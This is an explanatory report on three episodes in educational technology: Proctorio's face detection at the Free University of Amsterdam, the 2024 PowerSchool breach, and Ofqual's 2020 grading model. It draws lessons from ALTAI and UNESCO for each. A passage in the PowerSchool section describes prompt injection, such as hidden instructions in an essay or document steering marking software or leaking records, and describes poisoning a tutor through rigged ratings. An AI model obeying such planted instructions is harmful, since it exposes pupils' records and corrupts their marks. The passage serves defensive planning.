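Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at the Free University of Amsterdam (Vrije Universiteit, or VU) in 2020–21. The university used Proctorio, a program that checked students through their webcams before it let them see the questions. The program sometimes failed to find Pocornie's face and occasionally removed her from an exam with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). She said it could detect her only with a light pointing straight at her. Pocornie is Black and suspected her skin colour was the reason.

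The university said it could not establish an objective link between Pocornie's skin colour and the software's performance, and thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation. It asked the supplier, which replied that an external investigation had found nothing wrong. The education minister told parliament in a written answer of September 2022 that the study was confidential (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2022), so Pocornie could not examine this evidence against her claim.

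She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. Dutch law counts a neutral practice as indirect discrimination if it particularly harms people of a certain race, for example, and the university cannot justify it. The Institute dealt with the burden of proof in stages:

1. The student presents facts that suggest discrimination. Pocornie showed that the software had put her at a disadvantage, and pointed to research finding that face detection generally works worse on darker skin.
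2. If the facts are enough for a presumption, the university has to rebut it. In its interim ruling of 7 December 2022 the Institute found the presumption established and the university's evidence insufficient.
3. The university gets time to respond. It had ten weeks, according to Privacy-Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd*.

This helped her greatly, because a student cannot see how the program works. In the other Amsterdam case, which was based mainly on data protection law, the courts instead expected the student council to show that less intrusive ways of preventing fraud would work equally well, and the council lost. The appeal court also refused to make the university explain fully how the software detected suspicious behaviour, since this could help students cheat.

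The final ruling, in October 2023, went mostly against Pocornie. The university showed that her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses, according to *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* in Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper. The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software for discrimination in advance. It accepted that the university had relied on what Proctorio told it under the pressure of the pandemic.

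The Institute did fault the university for waiting seven months before dealing with her complaint, a delay it attributed to racial discrimination. The university apologised and said it would review its complaints procedures and reconsider remote exams. The ruling is not binding (NL Times, *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*, 2023).

The Institute decided only why one student had trouble logging in, not how often Proctorio misses dark faces in general, although some headlines made it sound as if the software had been cleared. A user's glasses are also a poor excuse for login problems in a program meant for students. A university that buys such software today, with months to prepare, cannot count on the allowance that the Institute made for the pandemic.

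### What an error rate by skin tone would have to show

Giannopoulou and colleagues cite several studies in which facial recognition software was systematically better at recognising white people, particularly white men. Such findings were enough to create a presumption against the Free University. They do not establish how often a particular product fails, because products differ in their algorithms and training data, and suppliers update them. Measuring that requires testing the version the university will use on the kinds of webcams its students own.

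A single accuracy figure from the supplier is not enough, because it can hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam, 50 of them with dark skin, and the software fails to detect 2% of the lighter faces and 8% of the darker ones. It misses 19 students with lighter skin and 4 with dark skin, so the supplier can truthfully advertise a success rate of 97.7%, even though a student with dark skin is four times as likely to be locked out.

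Results from small groups are unreliable. If a course has ten students with dark skin and the true failure rate is 2% for everybody, there is nearly a one in five chance that the software will fail for at least one of them. A single failure in a course therefore proves little about whether the software is biased, and neither does a trial run with no failures. Universities would do better to pool their tests or demand results by skin tone from the supplier before signing a contract.

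A test also has to count missed faces, which keep honest students out of the exam, separately from false flags, which bring them under suspicion afterwards. In a footnote to ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warned that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some applications and suggested monitoring false positives and false negatives as well. Any such test needs a definition of fairness and data on students' skin colour, which is subject to the conditions in Article 4a of the AI Act.

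### What the two texts ask about privacy

The table sets the privacy questions that the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for ALTAI beside the matching paragraphs of the UNESCO Recommendation.

| Subject | ALTAI | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Lists a "Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)" among possible measures | "Algorithmic systems require adequate privacy impact assessments" (34) |
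| Legal basis | No question | "a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis" (33) |
| Consent | "Did you implement the right to withdraw consent" | "including informed consent" (33) |
| Amount of data | "Data minimisation, in particular personal data" | Nothing beyond "what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims or objectives" (25) |
| Access to data | "limiting access to qualified personnel", and logging it | People can "access and erase their personal data" (73) |
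| Sensitive data | Asks whether developers used "special categories of personal data" | Full security for "biometric, genetic and health data" (74) |
| Transfers abroad | No question | Appropriate protection where data are "transferred cross-border" (73) |
| Complaints | "mechanisms that allow flagging issues related to privacy" | "effective independent oversight" (73) |
| Learners | No question | AI supports learning "without extracting sensitive information" (104) |

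ALTAI is closer to the daily work of a university's IT office, but its wording is weak. The experts asked whether an organisation had put in place "any of the following measures", then listed impact assessments, access limits, data minimisation and others. Bocconi had an impact assessment and could truthfully have answered yes on that basis alone. The experts added that the GDPR makes some of the measures compulsory, but did not say which.

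UNESCO's text covers more of what went wrong at Bocconi, including the legal basis and the transfers. But paragraph 33 gives informed consent as an example of a valid basis and does not mention that a student may not be free to refuse. A ministry outside Europe that copied the paragraph into law could permit what the Swedish and Italian authorities punished. The ministry would need to add that consent does not count where refusing would put the student at a disadvantage.

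Paragraph 104 comes closest to the Italian authority's current guidance, since a biometric template is clearly sensitive information. However, it refers to AI that supports learning, and a supplier could argue that taking an exam does not count as learning.

### What a university must do before the first exam

The rulings and the two texts together give a list of things to check before any student logs in. "Law" here means EU law or the national equality law based on it.

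| Before the first exam | Law | ALTAI | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that this exam needs monitoring and that a milder method would not do | GDPR, Articles 5 and 35 | Yes, in the rights questions that precede the list | Paragraphs 26 and 57 |
| Find a legal basis other than consent, and a specific law for any biometric data | GDPR, Articles 6 and 9 | No | Paragraph 33, which accepts consent |
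| Finish the impact assessment, and consult the authority if the risk stays high | GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | Assessment only | Assessment only, paragraph 34 |
| Switch off every function the exam does not need | GDPR, Articles 5 and 25 | Yes | Paragraphs 25 and 34 |
| Set a date for deleting recordings | GDPR, Article 5 | Indirectly, through the right to be forgotten | In general terms, paragraph 32 |
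| Tell each student what the software records, how it produces flags and where the data go | GDPR, Article 13 | Partly, under transparency | Paragraph 38, in general terms |
| Sign a contract with the supplier and check any transfer abroad | GDPR, Articles 28, 44 and 46 | No | Transfers only, paragraph 73 |
| Test whether the software finds faces of every skin tone | No express duty yet, but equality law makes the university answer for the result | Yes | "all reasonable efforts" against bias, paragraph 29 |
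| Train the reviewers and tell them what a flag means | AI Act, Article 26, from December 2027 | Yes | No |
| Name a person who handles complaints, with a deadline | Equality law forbids discriminatory handling but sets no deadline | A complaints route, without a deadline | Review by a named member of staff, paragraph 38 |

The first three steps come before the supplier's contract. The university should take them separately for each exam, because recording may be justified for a multiple-choice pharmacology test but not for a history essay.

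From December 2027, software that monitors candidates and detects cheating will usually also be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act's ban on inferring students' emotions already applies.

The law is weakest on the testing of monitoring tools, which is also where students have most to lose. Giannopoulou and colleagues argue that equality law already requires universities to make sure in advance that a tool does not unduly disadvantage anyone. The Dutch Institute did not go that far in Pocornie's case. Until a court settles the point, a university can put this requirement into its purchasing rules and refuse any product whose supplier keeps its test results secret.

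The complaints deadline is the easiest measure to adopt. The Free University took seven months to answer a complaint about its software. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to answer a person's request about their data, and a university could use the same limit for complaints about its software.

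## Security: the PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool is an American company whose student information system stores schools' records on enrolment, attendance, marks and health. The thief who broke into that system in 2024 attacked a database, not an AI tool, but the breach is relevant to AI in education because classroom AI tools use such records. A tutoring app that adapts to a pupil needs her marks, and an assistant that answers parents' questions needs the attendance register and the family's contact details. Checking these tools does little to protect pupils if the records they use are easy to steal.

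### How the thief got in

PowerSchool's support staff used a web portal, PowerSource, to open a school's database and fix problems. In 2024 someone obtained the user name and password of a subcontractor who did this work. Outside experts never found out how, according to the Ontario Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025).

The missing safeguard was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code on a phone. The student database had it, but the portal leading into the database did not. PowerSchool said the portal was old and had not been designed to support it. Company policy required multi-factor authentication only on systems that supported it, so the policy did not cover the portal.

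The dates below come from the Ontario investigation and the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2024 | Matthew Lane, a student in Massachusetts, uses the subcontractor's login and takes one customer's data |
| 19–20 December 2024 | He rents a server in Ukraine and moves students' and teachers' data to it |
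| 28 December 2024 | PowerSchool receives a demand for 30 Bitcoin, about $2.85 million, and discovers the theft |
| 7 January 2025 | PowerSchool tells the school authorities |
| Around January 2025 | PowerSchool pays a ransom |
| 4 May 2025 | School boards in Toronto and Peel, among others, receive a new demand over the same data |
| 14 October 2025 | A federal judge sentences Lane to four years in prison |

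The court papers do not name PowerSchool, but the company confirmed to Global News (2025) that Lane was behind its breach. Lane's prison sentence also covers his extortion of a telecommunications company, and the judge ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution and a $25,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, 2025). That release dates his guilty plea to June 2024, before the theft, which must be an error for June 2025.

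PowerSchool could not have confirmed the September theft from its own records. Its experts saw that someone had used the stolen login between 16 August and 17 September, but the database logs did not go back far enough to show what that person did. A warning at that point could have prevented the much larger theft in December.

### What he took

Lane's ransom demand mentioned more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. These figures may be unreliable, because PowerSchool's website advertised "60 million+ students" at the time, and Lane could have copied the number from there. The regulators' counts are more reliable. They found that the breach affected about 5.2 million people in Canada, including 3.86 million in Ontario and over 700,000 in Alberta.

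The stolen data varied by school. In Ontario they included home addresses, health card numbers, disciplinary notes and locker combinations. PowerSchool disputed that the data were highly sensitive, and said that most schools left the medical alert field empty or wrote "none" in it. This may well be true, but the Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) reports that about 18% of student records at one large Alberta authority, nearly 106,000, had something in that field. Another 15,564 had an entry in the guardianship alert field, such as a note that a custody order exists.

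### What the ransom bought

PowerSchool has not said how much it paid, according to *PowerSchool hacker pleads guilty released on personal recognizance bond* (2025). On 7 May 2025, three days after the new demands reached the school boards, it publicly admitted paying. PowerSchool says the thieves showed it a video of the files being deleted and blamed the new emails on a rogue member of the group.

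Lane had given a similar account in May 2024, while he was extorting the telecommunications company. When the company reminded him of an earlier message that several copies of its data were already circulating, he answered that a member of his group had "split off with the data". The Ontario investigator advised schools to assume that thieves still have the data they stole. As of November 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had published or sold the PowerSchool data.

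### Remote access that stayed open

The stolen login opened a school's database only if the school's remote support setting was on. Accounts differ on who had turned it on. PowerSchool told the Ontario investigator that the default was off and that many boards had chosen "always on". It told the Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner that the default was on for the first 30 days after installation and off after that.

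The Alberta commissioner thought it highly unlikely that the setting had been off by default, partly because it was on at every authority that lost data. This is weak evidence, because the thief could get in only where the setting was on. The school authorities' testimony is better evidence. Two of the four that described the setting learned of it only after the breach. Three authorities also had another way to get support, in which their own staff approved each connection, so they had little need for a permanent one.

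The dispute matters less to schools than it seems, because they could have switched the setting off either way. PowerSchool says that Ontario institutions without "always on" were unaffected. Keeping the database on the school's own server did not help, because the setting worked the same way there.

### Certificates and contracts

Many Ontario boards had trusted PowerSchool's security certificates. An audit under the international standard ISO 27001 apparently covered the portal and found nothing wrong in June 2024, six months before the theft. A second audit and a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, covered the student database but not the portal. The boards' contracts usually entitled them to see audit reports, but PowerSchool withheld the 2024 reports until the commissioner's office intervened. Most boards had no routine for checking on the company, and many looked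 at the contract only when the service went wrong.

The Alberta commissioner accepted that the promises in the contracts would have met the legal standard if PowerSchool had kept them. But some Ontario agreements dated from 2011, and some boards had no signed agreement and only signed a new price quote at each renewal. Many contracts required schools to train their users in security every year and to use multi-factor authentication where available, but did not require the same of PowerSchool's staff.

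Some contracts required PowerSchool to report a breach within 24, 48 or 72 hours, and others set no deadline. The company took ten days. It argued that it first had to confirm whose data the thief had taken. The Alberta commissioner answered that the 72-hour deadline in contracts there started when an intruder was discovered. A school can act on an early, incomplete warning by telling parents to watch for suspicious messages.

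### Records from 1965

Some of the stolen records should no longer have existed. Peel's records went back to 1965 and Toronto's to 1985, while one small Catholic board lost nothing older than 2020. Many Ontario institutions admitted that some of the data had no use once a student or teacher had left. Most of those asked also admitted they had no authority to collect students' health card, social insurance or insurance policy numbers. *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026), on the Newfoundland and Labrador commissioner's inquiry into the province's education department, likewise found that the breach reached far beyond current pupils and teachers.

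Getting old data deleted can be difficult. One Alberta school division ended its contract with PowerSchool in 2021. In July 2022 it noticed that its database was still online and asked the company to remove it, and PowerSchool said it had done so. When the division learned of the breach in January 2025, it tried the old login, which still worked. The stolen data included the division's records. PowerSchool has since promised former customers a certificate of destruction.

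### How much a school could have done

Several Alberta authorities thought the commissioner was asking too much. One objected to being judged with hindsight. Another said that a school division lacks the skill and legal power to inspect a global supplier's data centres. A third said that large boards had no other product for sending the province the data it requires. The commissioner accepted much of this. She recommended that the government consider buying such software on schools' behalf and paying for independent evaluations. Ontario's commissioner urged boards to negotiate together and share their analyses of audit reports.

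Alberta's law treated a contractor as the school authority's own employee, so the authorities were responsible for PowerSchool's failings, and both commissioners found that schools had broken the law. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) treated PowerSchool more leniently, ending his investigation in return for promises of better security, which he is monitoring.

The schools' defence is convincing for the portal's design, which they could not change, but much weaker for the remote access setting, the old records and the health card numbers, all of which they largely controlled.

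### Eight checks for a school

The table turns the findings into operational requirements. The commissioners left many of the intervals open, so most of those here are suggestions.

| Finding | Requirement | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access stayed on | The IT manager keeps it off and opens it for one support request at a time | The setting, checked monthly |
| The portal needed only a password | The supplier uses multi-factor authentication on every route to the records, including support tools | A written list of all routes, before signing and then yearly |
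| Audits left out the portal | The IT manager compares the scope of each audit with that list | A dated note of anything missing |
| Logs were too short | The supplier keeps access logs for 13 months | An entry from a year ago, produced on request |
| Schools heard after ten days | The contract sets a deadline in hours from the discovery of an intruder | The clause, and a named person who receives the call |
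| Records went back to 1965 | The records officer deletes expired files every summer | The date of the oldest record |
| Schools collected numbers they did not need | The head removes those fields from the enrolment form and the database | The current list of fields |
| A former customer's data stayed online | The supplier deletes everything within 30 days of the contract's end | A certificate, and a login that fails |

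Either of the first two would probably have kept Lane out. The others would have revealed the weakness earlier or limited the damage. All of them apply equally to an AI tool that stores or reads pupils' records.

### What an AI tool adds

An AI tool can also fail in ways that an ordinary database does not. Three are particularly relevant to schools.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A pupil could hide a sentence in an essay telling the marking software to mark generously. More seriously, hidden instructions in an outside document could make an AI assistant reveal records it can open. Multi-factor authentication does not prevent this, because the teacher who opened the document has logged in properly. Better protection comes from limiting the assistant's access to what the task requires and having a person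 approve anything it sends or changes.

An assistant with access to every record may reveal one family's custody dispute to another even if nobody has broken in. A school can test for this before launch and after each update by creating two fictitious pupils, giving one an invented allergy, and trying to get the assistant to reveal it from the other's account. Failing the test is reason enough to stop, though passing does not prove that the tool is safe. Models can also reproduce parts of their training data, and deleting a pupil from the database does not remove her from a model that a supplier has already trained on her records. The contract should therefore settle in advance whether the supplier may train on pupils' records.

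Someone who tampers with the data a model learns from can change its behaviour. If a tutoring product learns from pupils' ratings, a group of pupils could teach it wrong answers by rating those answers highly. Because no data goes missing, people may not notice the tampering. A teacher can check for it by asking the tool the same set of questions with known answers every month and comparing the results.

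Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to guard against attacks of this kind, but ordinary tutoring tools are not in that category. Alberta's new privacy law covers more of them. Since 11 June 2026, the province's public school authorities have needed written policies on how automated systems use personal information, including the safeguards. Anyone who asks for a copy should get one within 30 business days, though the authority may omit details that would weaken its security. The law also treats all data about minors as highly sensitive, so a new AI tool that uses pupils' records needs a privacy impact assessment, which the authority must send to the commissioner.

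### Which text would have led to the portal

In ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked organisations, among other security questions, whether the system has a security certificate, whether anyone has tried to break into it, and what entry points an attacker could use. A board that asked PowerSchool the first two questions would have heard yes to both and been falsely reassured. The question about entry points is more useful because it could have led a persistent IT manager to the support portal. However, its examples concern attacks on the model, such as tampered training data, rather than a contractor's password.

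UNESCO's principle of safety and security covers weaknesses throughout a system's life. It gives a ministry a good reason to pay for security tests, but it does not specify where a school should look for weaknesses. UNESCO's privacy principle is more useful for the old records, because it protects data until they are deleted.

ALTAI would have come closer, but probably not close enough. Both texts are about AI systems, so a school that applied either to a new AI tutor would examine the tutor and might never reach the record system behind it, let alone that system's support portal. PowerSchool's penetration testers had the same problem, because their assignment ended at the student database. A school can avoid this by starting from the pupils' records and listing every person, program and supplier that can open them, whether or not AI is involved.

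## Fairness: England's exam grades of 2020

In August 2020, students in England received A-level grades calculated by a statistical model, because Covid-19 had stopped the exams. Four days later the regulator, Ofqual, gave in to public anger and withdrew the grades. The model was a fixed series of calculations that few people would call AI. But it was used to decide grades that count, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use of AI. To design the model, Ofqual had to decide what a fair grade is. Suppliers of marking software have to make the same decision, usually with much less publicity.

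### A year without exams

Pupils in England take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. A-level grades run from A* down to E, and universities select students largely on these grades. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary announced that the summer's exams would not take place, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). On 31 March he directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that grades followed a similar profile to those of earlier years. This largely fixed the national distribution of grades before any student had been graded.

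Ofqual asked schools and colleges for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and a ranking of the students within each grade. Teachers had to keep both secret from students and parents so that nobody could pressure them. Schools submitted more than five million grades and rank positions in early June.

Earlier research had found that teachers predict about half of their students' grades correctly, guess too high for a third and too low for a sixth. They are better at putting students in order, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between their estimates and the actual results, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ofqual therefore relied on teachers' rankings and, for most students, disregarded the grades they had estimated.

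### How the model set grades

Ofqual compared eleven approaches and chose one called direct centre-level performance ("centre" is the official word for a school or college that enters candidates). In this model, a school's past results largely decided how many of each grade it received, and the teachers' ranking decided who got them. For A levels it worked like this:

1. Ofqual took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
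2. From national data, it worked out how well students with a given level of GCSE results usually do in that A level. It sorted them into ten groups. In its example subject, 78.6% of the top group got an A or better, against 1.1% of the bottom group.
3. It used these figures to predict results for the school's past students and for this year's. The difference showed whether this year's class was stronger or weaker.
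4. It adjusted the school's past results by that difference.
5. It laid the teachers' ranking over the adjusted results, so that the top students got the top grades until these ran out.
6. It placed all students in the country on one scale and moved the grade boundaries to fit a national prediction. Students close to a boundary changed grade first.

Step 4 is the core of the model. In Ofqual's notation the formula is:

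Pₖⱼ = (1 − rⱼ)cₖⱼ + rⱼ(cₖⱼ + qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

It simplifies to:

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | A grade, such as B |
| j | A school or college |
| Pₖⱼ | The share of this year's candidates at school j who should get grade k or higher |
| cₖⱼ | The share of the school's past candidates who got grade k or higher |
| qₖⱼ | The share of this year's candidates who would get grade k or higher if they did as well as similar students nationally |
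| pₖⱼ | The same prediction for the school's past candidates |
| rⱼ | The share of candidates whose earlier results Ofqual could trace, for this year or the past years, whichever is lower |

In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past candidates got a B or better. Based on GCSE results alone, the expected share was 38.3% for those candidates and 43.7% for the 2020 class. Ofqual could trace the earlier results of 89% of the class, so it added 89% of the difference to the school's past share. This gave 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%, so 17 of the 35 candidates got a B or better.

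If nobody has earlier results, r is zero and the model uses only the school's past results. This can happen to a whole year group. For GCSE candidates, the earlier results come from tests taken at 11, which the government also cancelled in 2020. Because of the missing data, Ofqual (2025) had to leave GCSEs out of its latest analysis of gaps between groups of students. Under the 2020 model, the GCSE grades of pupils who missed the tests would have depended entirely on how earlier pupils at their schools had done.

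### A class of 20

Suppose 20 students at a school take A-level history. Over the past three years, 10% of the school's history candidates got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. This year's class has GCSE results similar to those of earlier classes, so q equals p and no adjustment is needed. The class gets 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds, assigned to students solely by their rank. The teachers had predicted 4 As, 7 Bs, 7 Cs and 2 Ds.

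| Rank | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | A |
| 3–4 | A | B |
| 5–8 | B | B |
| 9–11 | B | C |
| 12–16 | C | C |
| 17–18 | C | D |
| 19–20 | D | D |

The third-ranked student gets a B, and would have got one whether her teachers had predicted an A* or a C, because the formula does not use their predictions. Seven of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers predicted, a slightly smaller share than nationally.

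Now suppose this year's class did better at GCSE, so that the predicted share of As is 5 points higher than for earlier classes, and Ofqual can trace 90% of the earlier results. The share of As rises from 10% to 14.5%, which is enough for three students. The third-ranked student now gets an A because the class did better at GCSE, even if her own results were no better than before.

### The exception for small classes

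A school that enters two students a year for Latin has too few past results to predict anything. Ofqual therefore let the teachers' grades stand in the smallest classes and gave them some weight in slightly larger ones. To measure size, Ofqual combined the number of candidates this year (n) with the number in the past data (h):

H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n + 0.5/h)

If H was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, their grades came only from the model. Between 5 and 15, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10.

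In a school whose class stayed the same size every year, classes of up to three students kept their teachers' grades, classes of four to nine got a mixture of the teachers' grades and the model's results, and classes of ten or more got the model's results. In a class of eight, for example, the teachers' grades counted for 30%, so if the teachers predicted four As and the model two, the class got three after rounding. A school with no past results in a subject kept its teachers' grades whatever the size of the class.

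The teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, so this exception helped students in small classes. Ofqual could have lowered everyone else's grades slightly to keep the national total the same, but it decided against this because doing so would have disadvantaged students in larger classes. It reasoned that without this adjustment, those students were no worse off in absolute terms. Their grades were unaffected, but a student from a class of 25 could still be at a disadvantage when competing with one from a class of three for a place to study medicine.

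The advantage depended heavily on the subject. In Latin, 72% of schools and colleges had so few candidates that the teachers' grades stood, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In music it was 17.5 points above, and in German 15.8. In psychology, which had few small classes, it was only 0.5 points above. Ofqual had expected about 5 extra points in German and 4 in Latin, based on a simulation with 2019 data that assumed teachers would put 30% of students one grade too high, but the teachers were much more generous than it assumed.

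### Which schools gained

The table shows the share of A-level grades that were A or A*, based on data the exam boards gave Ofqual shortly before results day. The last column gives the increase as a percentage of the 2019 share.

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, calculated | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 | 11% |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 | 10% |
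| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 | 7% |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | 1.2 | 3% |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 | 1% |
| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | 3.6 | 15% |

Private schools gained more than twice as many points as comprehensives, which understandably angered people. The likely cause of the gap is the exception for small classes, since private schools tend to have more of them and to offer subjects such as Latin. In relative terms, though, the two gained almost equally, and at grade C and above comprehensives gained slightly more points. Colleges fared worst on both measures. They usually teach large groups, so hardly any of their students benefited from a teacher's generous grade.

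Some of these differences may reflect changes in who took the exams. Even in 2019, with ordinary exams, the figure for private schools fell by 1.9 points.

### Lowered grades and students' backgrounds

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more.

The share of grades at C or better fell most for the poorest students. Teachers had given them a C or better 85.02% of the time, and the model reduced this to 74.6%, a fall of 10.42 percentage points, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). The fall was 9.49 points for the middle group and 8.34 for the best-off. However, better-off students lost more As and A*s than poorer ones, according to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020).

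Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020) reports Ofqual's explanation that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more, so those grades needed more correction. Ofqual added that better-off students already had higher results, which left less room for generous predictions. The second point is simple arithmetic. The first is harder to accept in an individual case, because it means treating the gap between a teacher's prediction and the school's usual results as the teacher's mistake, even when the student really had improved and the model was wrong.

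Comparing the calculated grades with 2019 instead of the teachers' predictions also gives a different result. The poorest group's share of grades at C or above rose by 2 points, from 72.6% to 74.6%, while the best-off group's rose by 0.7 points. However, the gap in As between students who qualify for free school meals and those who do not widened. It was 6.7 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 under the calculated grades. The model therefore cut poor students' grades the most relative to the teachers' predictions, but it left them no further behind overall than in a normal year.

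Ofqual could run such comparisons because the state keeps a database of pupils' ethnicity, first language and eligibility for free school meals. A single school or supplier would have to collect the sensitive data itself, under the AI Act's conditions for bias tests.

### How accurate the model was

Because nobody can know what grades the students of 2020 would have got, Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results from earlier years and comparing the predictions with the grades students had actually achieved. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of students, excluding schools and colleges with fewer than ten candidates. The same was true of 12 of 22 GCSE subjects, a lower share partly because less past data was available for the test. In GCSE English and mathematics, the prediction was within one grade for at least 99% of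 students.

"Within one grade" is a generous standard. If the model gave a student a B, she might have earned an A or a C, and that difference can decide whether she gets into her chosen university. Even by this standard, if accuracy is 90% and errors in different subjects are independent, about a quarter of students taking three A levels would have at least one result that was wrong by two or more grades.

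The test was also easier than the real task because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and ranked students by their actual exam marks instead. The test therefore measured how well the model worked with a perfect ranking, which teachers could not supply in 2020. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings.

Ofqual found that the model's accuracy was in a similar range to that of ordinary marking, in which examiners often give a different grade from the one a senior examiner would give. Exams are not perfectly reliable either. But the model's errors had nothing to do with what students had written, whereas an examiner who misjudges an essay has at least read it, and the student can ask for a second marking.

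In A-level biology, predictions were also less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual replied that the errors ran in both directions, so these schools were not at a disadvantage on average. Even if the errors cancelled out, students at these schools were more likely to get the wrong grade, just as some face detection systems fail more often on darker skin.

### The withdrawal

Students received their calculated grades on 13 August 2020. The next day the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, to review the models used across the United Kingdom. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar systems (Office for Statistics Regulation, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*), so the problem was not limited to Ofqual.

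On 17 August, Ofqual decided that students would get their teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. In *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, it admitted that the calculated grades had not commanded public confidence and apologised for the distress they had caused. The decision came three days before GCSE results day, so GCSE students did not get one set of grades and then another.

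### Three meanings of fairness

People on both sides of the argument said they wanted fair grades, but they meant different things.

| Meaning | What it requires | Calculated grades | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal standards | An A in 2020 is worth as much as an A in 2019 | Mostly met: 27.6% got an A or better, against 25.2% in 2019 | Not met: 37.7% |
| Equal treatment of groups | The method does not widen gaps between groups | Mostly met, if the gaps of earlier years are the baseline | Met somewhat less closely |
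| Judging the individual | A student's grade depends on what she can do | Not met | Met as far as the teacher judged well |

The design mainly followed the first meaning. Ofqual has a legal duty to maintain standards over time, and the education secretary's direction supported the same aim.

The second meaning is less clear than the table suggests, because it depends on the baseline. Ofqual tested whether the relationship between background and results stayed the same as in 2018 and 2019. Those earlier gaps partly reflect worse-funded schools and less help at home, so a student from a poor area might well object that this is the wrong test. But an exam regulator cannot correct those inequalities by changing grades, and to try, Ofqual would have had to decide how large each gap should be. It considered adjusting grades by social background, ethnicity or gender to remove any bias in the teachers'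 judgements. It rejected the idea because it could not tell which schools' judgements were biased, and because the change would have moved students up or down the ranking because of these characteristics.

The model failed the third meaning most clearly for strong students at schools with weak results. Suppose a school has had no A* in mathematics for three years, and one of its 20 candidates now has outstanding GCSEs while none of the others has a realistic chance of an A*. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of students in the top GCSE group get an A*. Averaged over the 20 candidates, this student's 36.1% chance gives the class a predicted A* share of 1.8%. The class needs a share of at least 2.5% for its first-ranked student to get the grade, so she misses out unless the final national adjustment moves the boundary in her favour. In an exam, she would have had roughly a one in three chance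 of an A*.

If a second student with equally good GCSEs joins the class, the share rises to 3.6% and one of the two gets an A*. The first student's grade may therefore depend on whether someone else chose mathematics, however hard she worked.

Ofqual knew about this problem before the A-level results came out. Its later report on such "outliers" describes an analysis, considered before then, of very able students at schools with more average intakes. It is hard to understand why Ofqual, having identified the students most at risk, did not have someone look at their work.

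Ofqual could not have removed the conflict between the three meanings by improving the formula. Judging a student individually requires evidence about that student, and the model used only her rank within her school and, as part of a class average, her GCSE results. Her rank is little help in comparing her with a student who has the same rank at another school. Using the school's past results to fill that gap kept standards stable but also caused the unfairness.

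### Ofqual's defence

The best argument for the model is how much grades rose without it. Under the final rule nobody could get less than the teachers' grade, so at least 37.7% of A-level grades must have been A or above, compared with 25.2% a year earlier. In 2019 that share had changed by only about one point. Students from 2019 and later years who competed with the 2020 group for jobs or university places had grades that looked worse for the same work.

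Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would perform on a good day. This was not dishonest, and each prediction can be reasonable, but every year some students have a bad day, so the predicted grades will be too high overall.

The second argument concerns fairness between schools. Ofqual's *Privacy impact statement* (2020) warned that, without a model, some schools' grades would be severe and others' generous. If one school set strict grades based on its past results and another gave everyone the benefit of the doubt, two equally good students could get different grades because the second school was more optimistic. Some schools had used their past results as a starting point, and Ofqual had published which years the model would draw on, to help them do so. These careful schools probably fared worst when the model was withdrawn.

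The evidence on groups also favours Ofqual to some extent. Its later analysis found that the calculated grades would have followed earlier links between background and results more closely than the final grades did, according to Schools Week's *Exams 2020*. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison with the 2018 and 2019 results. In both cases Ofqual was assessing its own work, but it published its method in great detail, and the underlying A-level figures support its findings.

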